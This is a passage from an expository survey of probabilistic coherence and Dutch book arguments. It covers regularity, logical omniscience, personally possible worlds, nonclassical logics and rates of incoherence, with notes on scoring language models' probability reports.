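One can still apply strict coherence to a finite list of questions. If one divides a one-metre line into a thousand equal sections, each section can have a probability of 0.001. Flaminio and colleagues also showed that the finite theorem doesn't need prices for a whole algebra, because a finite list of prices is strictly coherent exactly when some regular set of probabilities extends it. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, remarks that infinitely fine spinners do not come up in scientific practice. For the problem cases that do, he recommends ordinary probabilities that preserve "enough" regularity.

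One of Hájek's objections still applies when the lists are finite. A reasoner might face a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. If that hypothesis has any positive probability, then, as Greco explains the objection, every option has an infinite or undefined expected value, and the theory no longer gives a reason to choose one over another. This matters for a system that chooses actions with unlimited stakes, but the problem does not arise in a test whose bets each pay 1 or 0.

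### Possible in what sense

Regularity also depends on what "possible" means, and Hájek argues that the usual meanings give bad results. No law of logic rules out "Clinton is the number 17", so logical regularity requires a positive credence in it. Metaphysical regularity requires a positive credence only in what could really have been the case, which excludes Clinton being a number but includes a world with no thinking things. A reasoner with a positive credence in such a world would pay for a bet on it, but could never collect, because the bet wins only if the reasoner doesn't exist.

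Hájek finds it more plausible to count as possible whatever the reasoner has not ruled out, although the dart example still refutes that version. Tang points out in *Regularity Reformulated* that this version may also demand almost nothing. If being certain of a statement is enough to rule out its negation, anyone certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE complies with the rule just by being certain. Tang's own version permits a credence of 1 only where one can tell, without evidence, that nobody could hold that credence and be wrong. Under that rule, a person may be certain of "I exist" but not of the claim about asteroids.

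For a reasoner with limited computing power, some of the verdicts reverse depending on which worlds count as possible. Suppose first that a statement counts as possible until someone refutes it. In 2025 the Riemann hypothesis and its negation were then both possible, so strict coherence allowed a credence of 0.9 and forbade 0 and 1. More generally, it forbids certainty about anything not yet proved. The classical standard favoured a reasoner who picks 0 or 1 by tossing a coin over one who weighs the evidence, but strict coherence with these worlds faults only the coin-tosser.

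Suppose that only true logical possibilities count. Strict coherence then requires certainty about every theorem, as classical coherence does, and also forbids certainty about contingent facts. The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November 2026, is true in every such world, so by this standard a reasoner in 2025 should have been certain of it, although nobody could yet prove it. The reasoner should not have been quite certain that Paris is the capital of France. The same reasoner must also give a positive credence to "I made a slip when I checked this proof" while staying completely certain of the theorem, which is the conflict that troubled Christensen.

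Greco objects that only a logically omniscient reasoner could be regular, because there are too many coherent hypotheses for a limited reasoner to give each one some weight. Poker players, for example, consider which of the 52 standard cards an opponent may hold, but not a "countess of clovers". Reserving 1% for "something else" helps little, because it is hard to say what evidence to expect, or how well any action would turn out, if something else is true. For Greco, being open-minded means being willing to replace the list of possibilities when events warrant it. On this view, a credence of 0 can be harmless if the reasoner abandons it once the countess appears on the table. An evaluator could test a language model for this willingness by presenting strong evidence for an event that the model has put at 0%, then asking for the probability again.

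### Reports of 0% and 100%

A reported 0% may not express certainty. If a system rounds to whole percentages, 0% can stand for any credence below 0.5%. Betting at the rounded figures can guarantee a loss, which is worse than a weak Dutch book. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning, which rounds to 0%. An opponent could take the bets on all 1,000 tickets for nothing and collect 1.00 whichever ticket wins. An evaluator should therefore ask for more decimal places or for odds before treating a 0 as certainty.

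The penalty for assigning 100% to a false statement depends heavily on the scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the truth. If a statement is false, this penalty is 4.6 for a forecaster who reported 99%, 6.9 for one who reported 99.9%, and infinite for one who reported 100%. Squared error never exceeds 1 for a single statement. A forecaster with a credence of 0.999 who rounds it up to 1 adds only 0.000001 to its expected squared error, but makes its expected logarithmic penalty infinite.

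Evaluators can avoid the infinity by replacing 100% with a number just below it, but the choice of number can decide which of two systems wins. Suppose two systems judge the same 100 statements, of which 99 are true. System A reports 100% for every statement and System B reports 97%.

| Total penalty (lower is better) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Logarithmic, reading 100% as 99% | 5.6 | 6.5 |
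| Logarithmic, reading 100% as 99.9% | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Logarithmic, reading 100% as stated | infinite | 6.5 |

An evaluator who uses the logarithmic score should decide before seeing the answers how to interpret a reported 100%, and should tell the systems being evaluated. They can report their credences sensibly only if they know how the evaluator will interpret the reports.

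## Which worlds count as possible

Weak and strict coherence both presuppose a list of possible worlds, and de Finetti's theorem holds for any such list. If a reasoner prices finitely many statements, the coherent prices are the weighted averages of the statements' truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) across the worlds on the list.

### The actual world alone

The shortest list of possible worlds contains only the actual world. The only weighted average of a single world is that world itself, so a coherent reasoner would have to give credence 1 to every truth, including truths about tomorrow's weather, and 0 to every falsehood. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, uses an example to show why this is too strict. Betty knows that someone has just tossed a fair coin but cannot see how it landed. She buys a bet on heads for 0.50. The coin landed tails, so she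 loses her money, but there was nothing wrong with her credence. Mahtani quotes Peter Milne, who wrote in 1991 that an opponent does not have a Dutch book if he "has not guaranteed profit on all possible outcomes, just on the actual one".

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, adds that anyone who calls Betty irrational is confusing the best choice with the rational one. An opponent who had seen the coin could beat her every time by offering the bet on heads only after tails, but this would depend on what the opponent knew. (A long record of losses can still count against a forecaster, for different reasons.)

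A longer list contains every way things could really have been. George Orwell was Eric Blair and, on the standard account of names, both names refer to the same man in every world where he exists. A reader with a credence of 0.9 in "Orwell was Blair" is then open to a sure loss just for not knowing a fact of literary history. Mahtani (2020), in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, describes a way to avoid this by keeping the same worlds but changing how the bets pay. In one of these worlds, one man published *1984* as George Orwell while another man, Eric Blair, wrote nothing. Someone who learned that this was the actual world would conclude that Orwell was not Blair, so a bet on "Orwell was Blair" can count as lost there. This change doesn't help with theorems, because an ideal reasoner would accept a theorem whichever possible world were actual.

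### Worlds where the reasoner's credences stay the same

Coherence is supposed to depend only on a reasoner's credences. That suggests holding the credences fixed and letting the rest of the world vary. Mahtani imagines an opponent who knows only the reasoner's credences and must design bets that are bound to win. She attributes this reading to Milne.

Statements about a reasoner's own credences cause a problem. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 in "London is a capital city", but she is only 0.8 confident that this is her credence. The opponent pays her 0.80 for a bet on which she must pay 1 if her credence in the statement about London is 0.75. Since it is, she loses 0.20 in every world where she has these credences. On this reading, a coherent reasoner must be certain of all its own credences.

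Mahtani's Delia gets into similar trouble over her future credences. Early in the evening, her credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.7. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and have an irrational credence of 0.9, and she doesn't treat that possibility as evidence about kebabs. An opponent who bets with her and can check her credence at 10 p.m. wins 0.04 whatever happens.

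| Delia's bet | Credence becomes 0.9, kebabs healthy | Credence becomes 0.9, kebabs unhealthy | Credence does not become 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for 0.04 a bet that pays 0.20 if her credence becomes 0.9 | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Sells for 0.70 a bet on "healthy", void unless her credence becomes 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Buys for 0.90, at 10 p.m., a bet on "healthy", on offer only if her credence is then 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
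| Total | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

It seems perverse to count Delia's sensible distrust of her drunken self as incoherence. Charlotte's case is less clear. Mahtani compares her to someone who doesn't know their own blood group. Pust (2021), in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, finds the comparison strained, because people can discover their credences by introspection, and credences are what a test of rationality evaluates. Even so, her fault differs from that of a reasoner who prices "rain" at 0.6 and "no rain" at 0.5. Those prices conflict whatever the facts are, whereas Charlotte's 0.8 loses money only because of a fact about her. A language model that misjudges what probability it would give to a question has the same kind of fault, and an evaluator would do better to record it as poor self-knowledge than as incoherence.

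### Every interpretation of the words

Mahtani's own answer comes from logic. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if some interpretation makes them all true. An interpretation keeps the meaning of logical words such as "not", "and" and "all" but may give any meaning to the rest. "All pencils are fish" is consistent because it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. Mahtani therefore calls a reasoner incoherent only if some set of bets it accepts would lose under every interpretation.

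The rain prices still fail this test. Whatever "rain" means, exactly one of the two statements is true, so the reasoner still loses 0.10. Charlotte passes because if "credence" meant half of what it now means, her credence in the statement about London would be 0.375, so the statement "my credence is 0.75" would be false and she would keep the 0.80. Delia passes for a similar reason.

Pust objects that the test also passes reasoners who are plainly incoherent. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.4 that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, but only 0.2 that Ann is taller than Carl. If each bet pays 1, the reasoner will buy a bet on the first statement for 0.40 and sell a bet on the second for 0.20, losing at least 0.20 whatever their heights. But if "taller than" meant "a parent of", the first statement could be true and the second false, and the reasoner would gain 0.80,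 so it passes the test. The test also does not require certainty that nothing is both red and green all over.

One could count more words as logical. Logicians have built formal systems for "knows", for "I" and "now", and for credence. Pust replies that an opponent who understood those words could see that Charlotte's second statement is about her present credence in the first, so Charlotte would again face the losing bet. Even this wider logic would not cover facts about height and colour.

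The test does little for mathematics either. If "prime" and "number" can mean anything, a reasoner can safely price the Riemann hypothesis alone at 0.9. But a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and if it derives the hypothesis from them by logic alone, then "if these axioms are true, so is the hypothesis" is true under every interpretation. If such a proof exists, a coherent reasoner in 2025 would have had to price that conditional at 1, even though nobody had found the proof.

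Mahtani has since become more sceptical of what these theorems can show. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* she considers combining the results of the different readings, accepting all of them, or choosing one as correct. She finds problems with each option and concludes that the theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality. This conclusion matters less to someone evaluating a system for a particular purpose. Once evaluators have a reason to count some worlds and not others, they can still use the theorem to identify the answers that lose in every world that counts.

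### Whatever the reasoner has not ruled out

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a world counts as possible for a person until that person has ruled it out. He called such worlds personally possible. Pettigrew develops the proposal and defends it by appealing to the purpose of calling a choice irrational. A person can see that choosing an option is a mistake when another option is better in every world they have left open. If the other option is better in every logically possible world but not in all the worlds they have left open, seeing the mistake may require a proof they don't have.

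On Pettigrew's account, people rule out worlds by observation, by testimony, and by calculation and other kinds of thinking. Someone who has never worked through a proof that there are infinitely many primes may leave open a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Pettigrew does not say what such an impossible world is made of. He requires only that each world make every statement under discussion either true or false, which is all de Finetti's theorem needs.

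Suppose a reasoner gives A a credence of 0.4 and B a credence of 0.3. It also has a credence in a third statement, C, which is in fact "A or B", although the reasoner may not have noticed. What it has worked out determines which credences in C are coherent:

| What the reasoner has worked out | Worlds left open | Coherent credences in C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how A, B and C are related | 8 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
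| C is "A or B" | 4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| C is "A or B", and A and B exclude each other | 3 | Exactly 0.7 |

A credence of 0.6 in C is coherent until the reasoner discovers that A and B exclude each other. An opponent can then sell it the bets on A and B for 0.70 and buy the bet on C from it for 0.60. The payouts cancel in all three remaining worlds, so the reasoner loses 0.10.

Pettigrew also explains how to revise credences after learning some logic. Suppose the credences in A, B and "A or B" are 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4, and the reasoner understands "or". Only one set of weights produces these credences: 2/12 on the world where both statements are true, 1/12 on the one where only A is, 6/12 on the one where only B is, and 3/12 on the one where neither is. If the reasoner then works out that A and B can't both be true, it should delete the first world and scale up the other weights until they add to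 1. The new credences are 1/10, 6/10 and 7/10. If a reasoner plans to revise its credences in a way that no such weights could produce, a set of bets made before and after the discovery can guarantee it a loss.

### Logical facts as things to learn

In 1983 Daniel Garber used Hacking's idea to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein discovered that his theory of gravity entailed the shift, and this seemed to support the theory. But he was already certain of the shift, so learning of it could not raise his credence in the theory. A logically omniscient reasoner could not raise its credence by discovering the entailment either, because it would have known from the start what the theory entailed.

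Garber treated "the theory entails the shift" as a simple statement with no internal logical structure, so that a reasoner can be unsure of it. Suppose a physicist who is certain of the shift assigns a credence of 0.3 to the theory being true and entailing the shift, 0.1 to its being true without entailing the shift, 0.2 to its being false but entailing the shift, and 0.4 to neither. The physicist's credence in the theory is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Learning that the theory entails the shift raises that credence to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

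Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane examined this move in 2012 using a truth table, which shows whether a formula is true or false for each combination of truth values of its parts. Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then", is a small example. Pettigrew points out that a logic student who has just learned the method may reasonably doubt the law before filling in the table. The table has four rows, and the formula is true in all of them. Following Garber, we can introduce a simple statement for each row, such as "row 1 comes out true". Suppose the student starts with a credence of 0.6 that all four rows come out true, and 0.1 for each of the four cases in which exactly one row comes out false. As the student completes the rows, the credence that all four come out true rises from 0.6 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.86 and finally 1.

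The credences are sensible here because the simple statements don't show that each row has only one possible answer. But Garber still required certainty in every tautology built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", including Peirce's law. If the student assigns a credence to the formula itself, instead of to the statement that all four rows come out true, that credence must be 1 before the student has filled in anything.

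Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal also restricts what a reasoner has to consider. It requires coherence only within a finite stock of sentences, which Gaifman called a local algebra, and counts only proofs made from those sentences. If the stock contains "82,717 is prime" and its negation, credences of 0.1 and 0.9 are coherent. If the reasoner adds the steps showing that 181 times 457 is 82,717, the credence that the number is prime must fall to 0. Coherence therefore depends on which sentences the reasoner is considering.

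Abram Demski has suggested a version for a program that searches for contradictions and keeps a record of the ones it finds. Every price must lie between 0 and 1. If the program has derived a contradiction from "not A", the price of A must be 1. If it has derived a contradiction from A and B together, the prices of A and B must add up to the price of "A or B". The imagined opponent has the same record and no further knowledge of logic.

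These three conditions do not rule out every loss that can be deduced from the record. Suppose the program has found that no two of the three runners can both win, and it prices their chances at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. It meets the conditions if it prices "the first or the second wins" at 1.0 and the other two pairs at 0.7 each. But the three findings together imply that at most one runner can win, so an opponent can sell the program all three single bets for 1.2 and pay out at most 1.

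### What a bet on a theorem pays

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane raised two objections to proposals of this kind. One is that it becomes unclear what the bets pay. A reasoner in 2025 could list a world in which a bet on the Riemann hypothesis paid 0, but no real bet could have ended that way.

A defender of Hacking could compare this with a bet on yesterday's football match. The result is already fixed, but someone who has not heard it reasonably allows that either team may have won. The comparison is imperfect because the losing team could have won, whereas the hypothesis could not have been false. A defender has to accept that "sure loss" now means a loss the reasoner is in a position to foresee.

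The bet could instead pay only if somebody publishes a proof by a certain date. Such a bet pays in some ordinary possible worlds and not in others, but it is a bet on what mathematicians will achieve. In 2025, one could sensibly have had a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis and 0.05 in a published proof by the end of 2026.

The other objection is that nobody's uncertainty matches the boundary of a restricted logic. Garber's reasoner recognises every tautology made with "and", "or" and "not", even one with a million symbols, but may be unsure of a short argument that uses "all" and "some". A mathematician may be certain of a deep theorem and make a mistake with a long but elementary formula. The objection is strong against Garber because his boundary is the same for everyone. Pettigrew avoids it by letting the list of worlds depend on what each individual has worked out, but an evaluator then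 has to find out what the individual has worked out. Seidenfeld and his colleagues instead kept the classical worlds and measured how incoherent a reasoner is.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid the difficulty by telling the language model how the claims are logically related. If the question states that A entails B and then asks for the probability of each, giving A the higher probability is hard to justify.

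### The reasoner who rules nothing out

Hacking's standard seems to reward laziness. In the example of A, B and C, a reasoner who has worked out nothing can have any credences at all. Sinan Dogramaci worried that such a standard is empty, because for any statement, there might be someone who hasn't ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the standard still constrains each person, though not everyone in the same way. Pettigrew has often proved that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p", so the standard requires him to be certain of it. If some lapse left his credence at 0.5, he would be incoherent.

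That reply doesn't apply to someone who never does any logic. Here Pettigrew, following Hacking, uses a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose a reasoner will choose whichever option looks best by its credences at the time, and can first learn something without using any resources. Good showed that the reasoner never expects to do worse by learning it, and expects to do better if the information might change its choice. When learning does use resources, the reasoner should still learn if the expected improvement is worth more than those resources.

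Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, provide a case to try this on. Professor Moriarty has arranged for someone to offer Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The first part is true only if it is sunny, the last only if it is windy, and the middle only if it is not both. The sentence is therefore a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. Suppose his credence in it is 0.3. If he takes the bet at once, his expected gain is 0.3 × £95 − 0.7 × £5 = £25. If he first works out whether the sentence is true, he will decline the bet when it is false, so his expected gain is 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. Watson should therefore think before betting unless thinking costs him more than £3.50.

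Pettigrew also uses Good's theorem to explain why an ideal reasoner would know all of logic without knowing the weather. For a reasoner with unlimited computing power, thinking uses up no resources, but observation still uses some. Smithies reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

However, the theorem calculates the value of thinking from the reasoner's own credences, so it does not help against a reasoner who is both lazy and overconfident. If Watson were certain that the sentence was true, he would expect to gain nothing by checking it, and Hacking's standard permits that certainty as long as he has not ruled out the worlds where the sentence is true. Strict coherence over his personally possible worlds would forbid that certainty, so he would always expect settling the question to improve his accuracy at least a little.

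On the other hand, the standard may still demand too much. Critics ask whether a statement might be true in all of a reasoner's remaining worlds without the reasoner realising it. Pettigrew answers that this can't happen, because the reasoner's own thinking ruled out the other worlds. But suppose a reasoner has ruled out every world where A is true and B false and, on another day, every world where B is true and C false. Then there is no remaining world where A is true and C false, because B would have to be either true or false there, and the reasoner has ruled out both cases. The standard now requires the reasoner to give C at least as much credence as A, even if it has never put the two steps together.

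Elga and Rayo use the same kind of chain to argue that any single set of credences that respects all the obvious entailments must also respect many that aren't obvious. Suppose each statement in a proof obviously follows from the one before. A reasoner who respects every step must have at least as much credence in each statement as in the one before it, and therefore at least as much in the last statement as in the first, however long the proof is.

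Elga and Rayo propose giving a reasoner several sets of credences, each coherent and each active in different circumstances. They compare two people who know the word "dreamt" and are trying to complete a six-letter word ending in MT. Both could spell the word in an essay, but only one can use that knowledge to fill in the blanks. In any given circumstance, Elga and Rayo require the rules for "and", "or" and "not" to hold only for the sentences the reasoner is attending to. When Watson examines the parts of Moriarty's sentence one after another, he learns how each part works and carries that information into all his sets of credences, until the sentence has a credence of 0 in every one. He can choose what to examine next by its expected gain.

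An example from Dogramaci shows that even this limited requirement can be too strict. A poker player waiting for a card from a full deck gives "ace" a credence of 4/52, "heart" 13/52 and "the ace of hearts" 1/52. The rules require a credence of 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", but most people would forgive a player who hadn't done the sum. Elga and Rayo accept that a realistic account of what is obvious would be untidy and would vary with the purpose of the evaluation.

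An evaluator who divides a mind into enough parts risks excusing almost any incoherence. If a language model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under another, the evaluator could say that the wordings activate different sets of credences. That may well be right, but an opponent who can ask the question both ways can still buy the bet from the model for 0.10 and sell it back for 0.90.

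### Bets that nobody settles

So far every bet has paid either 1 or 0, but a bet that depends on a conjecture being proved or refuted may never pay, because neither may ever happen. The additive rule for prices then weakens. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a bet pays 1 only when somebody proves the statement. A proof of either one also proves "A or B", but somebody can prove "A or B" without finding out which is true. The bet on "A or B" therefore pays at least as much as the bets on A and B together, and sometimes more.

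If the prices of A and B add up to more than the price of "A or B", an opponent can sell the reasoner the first two bets, buy the third from it, and be sure of a profit. If they add up to less, reversing the trades doesn't guarantee a profit, because the opponent would lose money if somebody proved "A or B" without proving either A or B individually. The sum can therefore be less than the price of "A or B", but not more. A reasoner in 2025 could have priced a bet on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 0.6 and a bet on a refutation at 0.1, leaving 0.3 for the possibility that neither would ever appear. A bet on "The hypothesis is true or it is not" would still have cost 1, because that has a one-line proof in ordinary logic.

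Brian Weatherson defends a different response, based on intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "A or B" must include a proof of A or a proof of B. The additive rule then holds exactly again, but the price of a bet on "the hypothesis is true or it is not" would change to 0.7 in the example, because nobody can collect on the bet until someone settles the hypothesis. The reasoner must still be omniscient, though only about intuitionistic logic.

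Other logics give a statement a third value besides true and false. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, build on a theorem that Jeff Paris published in 2005. As in the classical case, prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are weighted averages of the possible payouts. But someone has to decide what a bet pays when a statement has the third value. Three of these logics have the same truth tables and, on the philosopher Robbie Williams's reading, differ in this payout:

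| Logic | Payout on the third value | Prices of A and "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene's strong logic | 0 | Add up to 1 or less |
| Priest's logic of paradox | 1 | Add up to 1 or more |
| Symmetric logic | ½ | Add up to exactly 1 |

A reasoner that prices a statement at 0.6 and its negation at 0.1 is safe from a sure loss in the first logic but not in the other two.

Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that a sure loss shows much about rationality here. With three possible payouts, a single credence in A no longer determines the fair price of a bet on it, because the price also depends on how likely the third value is. They propose using a separate credence for each value instead. Suppose a reasoner gives a credence of 1/4 to A being true, 1/6 to its having the third value and 7/12 to its being false. The fair price in symmetric logic is 1/4 plus half of 1/6, which is 1/3. With the payouts of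 Kleene's logic the price is 1/4, and with those of Priest's it is 5/12. Since the same opinion can lead to all three prices, an evaluator who asks a language model to price an open conjecture needs to specify what the bet pays if nobody ever settles the conjecture.

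## Measuring how incoherent a reasoner is

The proposals so far allow for mathematical uncertainty by changing the worlds or the payouts. Another approach keeps the classical worlds, treats uncertainty about a theorem as incoherent, and measures how incoherent it is. For example, if three outcomes have a probability of 1/3 each, rounding to two decimal places gives prices that add up to 0.99, and rounding to ten gives prices that add up to 0.9999999999. Both sets of prices allow a sure loss, but it would be odd to call them equally defective.

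### Three rates of incoherence

An opponent can double a sure loss by doubling every bet, so the size of the loss alone is a poor measure of incoherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divided the loss by the amount at risk. They treated each bet as an investment in which a party sets aside the most it could lose, which they called the escrow. Dividing by the reasoner's total escrow gives the rate of loss, and dividing by the opponent's gives the rate of profit. Their papers of 2002 and 2003 also allowed dividing by the total stake, where the stake of a bet is the amount that changes hands if the statement is true (1 for a standard bet). Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, call this third rate the neutral rate and use it for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Each rate is the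 highest that any set of bets can guarantee.

Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and a reasoner prices each at 0.5. An opponent sells it one bet on each outcome, collects 1.50 and pays out 1.00, for a sure gain of 0.50. Each party could lose 0.50 on each bet, or 1.50 in total, so the rates of loss and profit are both 0.50/1.50, or 1/3. Together they stake 3.00, so the neutral rate is 0.50/3.00, or 1/6.

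With less even prices, the best bets depend on the rate. Suppose the prices are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. The opponent can sell bets on all three outcomes or leave out the cheap one:

| | Bets on all three outcomes | Bets on the first two only |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain for the opponent | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rate of loss | 0.50/1.50 = 0.33 | 0.40/1.40 = 0.29 |
| Rate of profit | 0.50/1.50 = 0.33 | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 |
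| Neutral rate | 0.50/3 = 0.17 | 0.40/2 = 0.20 |

Selling the bet on the third outcome brings the opponent only 0.10 but could cost them 0.90, so it lowers the rate of profit. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a similar example with prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, where leaving out the third bet raises the rate from 1/3 to 3/7.

Only the neutral rate works well for mathematics. If a reasoner has a credence of p in a theorem, an opponent can buy a bet on it for p and collect 1. The reasoner loses 1 − p in every world, so that is also the most it could lose, and the rate of loss is 1 whether p is 0.001 or 0.999. The opponent risks nothing, so calculating the rate of profit would mean dividing by zero. The neutral rate is 1 − p, which falls to 0 as the credence approaches 1. From here on, "degree of incoherence" means the neutral rate.

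The credence of 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 thus had a degree of incoherence of 0.1. Grading still has some of the oddities of the classical standard. Yuan's ten equal credences about a remote digit of pi have a degree of 0.9, much higher than the 0.05 for credences of 0.6 in "rain" and 0.5 in "no rain".

### Computing the largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the degree of incoherence with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which computers have standard methods. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the reasoner's prices, and let bᵢ be the number of bets on statement i that the opponent buys, with a negative number for bets it sells. In a given world, wᵢ is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false. The program makes g as large as possible while keeping to two conditions:

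- b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ≥ g in every world w
- |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

The condition on worlds makes g a guaranteed profit, and the cap on stakes keeps it finite.

Every linear program that has a solution also has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to find coherent prices c₁, …, cₙ that make the largest gap |cᵢ − pᵢ| as small as possible. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked therefore equals the largest correction the reasoner must make to any single price to reach the nearest coherent prices.

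Half of this is easy to prove. Suppose some coherent list c differs from p by at most t in every entry. Because c is coherent, its prices come from weights on the worlds, and the opponent's average profit under those weights is b₁(c₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(cₙ − pₙ). This average is at most t times the total stake, and the profit in the worst world is no greater than the average, so no set of bets can guarantee more than t times the total stake. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove the other half, that the best bets reach this bound exactly.

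With three outcomes at 0.5 each, the nearest coherent prices are 1/3 each, so every correction is 1/6, which matches the neutral rate. Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a share's next-day return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but total only 0.7833, so an opponent who buys a third of a bet on each of them and sells a third of a bet on the whole range is sure to gain about 0.011. Raising the first two prices and lowering the third, each by that amount, makes them coherent.

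The dual also limits how much incoherence rounding can introduce. Rounding coherent prices to two decimal places moves each by at most 0.005, so the rounded prices have a degree of incoherence of at most 0.005.

The program needs one condition for every world, so for long lists an evaluator may only be able to check pairs or triples of statements. Dragonevskiy shows that the largest profit found this way never falls as the groups get larger, so a limited search gives a lower bound on the true degree of incoherence.

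A different cap on the bets gives a different distance. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, limit the stake on each bet to 1 but don't limit the total stake. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the sum of the corrections needed to reach the nearest coherent list. For three outcomes at 0.5 each, this total correction is 0.5. When a reasoner rounds each ticket's chance to 0% in the 1,000-ticket lottery, the largest single correction is only 0.001, but the total correction is 1.

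### Pricing new bets from incoherent prices

A reasoner that cannot repair its prices may still have to set new ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues worked out how it can do so without increasing its rate of loss. Suppose exactly one of n outcomes will occur, the reasoner prices them at p₁, …, pₙ, and a new bet pays xᵢ if outcome i occurs. They call

μ = x₁p₁ + … + xₙpₙ

the pseudo-expectation of the bet. If the prices add up to 1, μ is the ordinary expected value and the only safe price. Otherwise, there is a range of safe prices.

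With three outcomes priced at 0.5 each, the pseudo-expectation of a bet on "the first or the second" is 1.0, and any price from 0.5 to 1.0 leaves the rate of loss at 1/3. If the three prices were only 1/6 each, the pseudo-expectation would be 1/3, which is too low. Only a price from 0.58 to 0.83 would avoid raising the rate of loss, because the three prices add up to 0.5 less than 1 and the new price must include some of that missing 0.5.

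The neutral rate rises more easily. With prices of 0.5 each, it stays at 1/6 only if the new price is between 0.50 and 0.83. If the reasoner prices "the first or the second" at 1.0, an opponent can sell it that bet and the bet on the third outcome for 1.50, pay out 1.00, and gain 0.50 on a total stake of 2. That raises the neutral rate to 1/4.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also consider a bet on the third outcome that is void if the second occurs. A coherent reasoner would price it at p₃/(p₁ + p₃), the ordinary formula for conditional probability. The formula is still useful to an incoherent reasoner whose prices don't add up to 1, because using it never raises their rate of loss. With prices of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it gives 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

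De Bona and Staffel describe a more general method from Staffel's earlier work. The reasoner picks a coherent list of probabilities that requires the smallest total correction to their current ones, then gives the new statement a probability that fits that list. This leaves the total correction unchanged. But if the new statement is a theorem, every coherent list assigns it probability 1, so the method doesn't help a reasoner who doesn't know it is a theorem.

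### Learning about a constant by sampling

Savage's example of a digit of pi raised the question of how a reasoner can learn from calculation if the answer is the same in every world. Seidenfeld and colleagues use a geometric version. A random point in a circle has a chance of 2/π, about 0.6366, of falling inside a square whose corners touch the circle. A statistician who knows pi only as far as 3.14159 can use such points to estimate the next digit.

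One way to keep her credences coherent is to hide the connection with pi from her. I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who knows more than the statistician and tells her only what she has agreed to hear. Here the assistant draws the points and reports whether each one falls in a region, without revealing that the region is the inscribed square. Her uncertainty about the region's share of the circle is then no different from uncertainty about the bias of a coin. In the example, after 10^16 draws she is more than 99.9% confident that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant knows that the share is 2/π and can tell her that, on this evidence, the next digit of pi is 2 with probability at least 0.999.

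She is coherent here only because she ignores something she could know. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that it is unclear how she would tell the assistant exactly which mathematical facts to leave out. They prefer to do without the assistant. In their version, the reasoner knows that the share is 2/π, accepts that any other price for it is incoherent, and still applies Bayes' rule to the draws.

For a constant, the degree of incoherence is the distance between the price and the true value. A reasoner that starts with its credence spread evenly over all shares from 0 to 1 sets a price of 0.5, so its degree of incoherence is 0.137. If 60 of the first 100 points fall in the square, the price becomes 61/102, or 0.598, and the degree falls to 0.039. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the degree almost surely approaches 0 as the draws continue, if the reasoner's initial credences rule out no possible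 share and its assumptions about how the draws work are sound.

Progress need not be steady. The first point has a 36% chance of missing the square, and a miss moves the price to 1/3 and raises the degree of incoherence to 0.303. The method is also slow, since each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many draws, and there are far quicker ways to calculate pi. More seriously, the method requires a quantity that one can sample, so it cannot be applied to the truth of the Riemann hypothesis.

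### Why it helps to come closer

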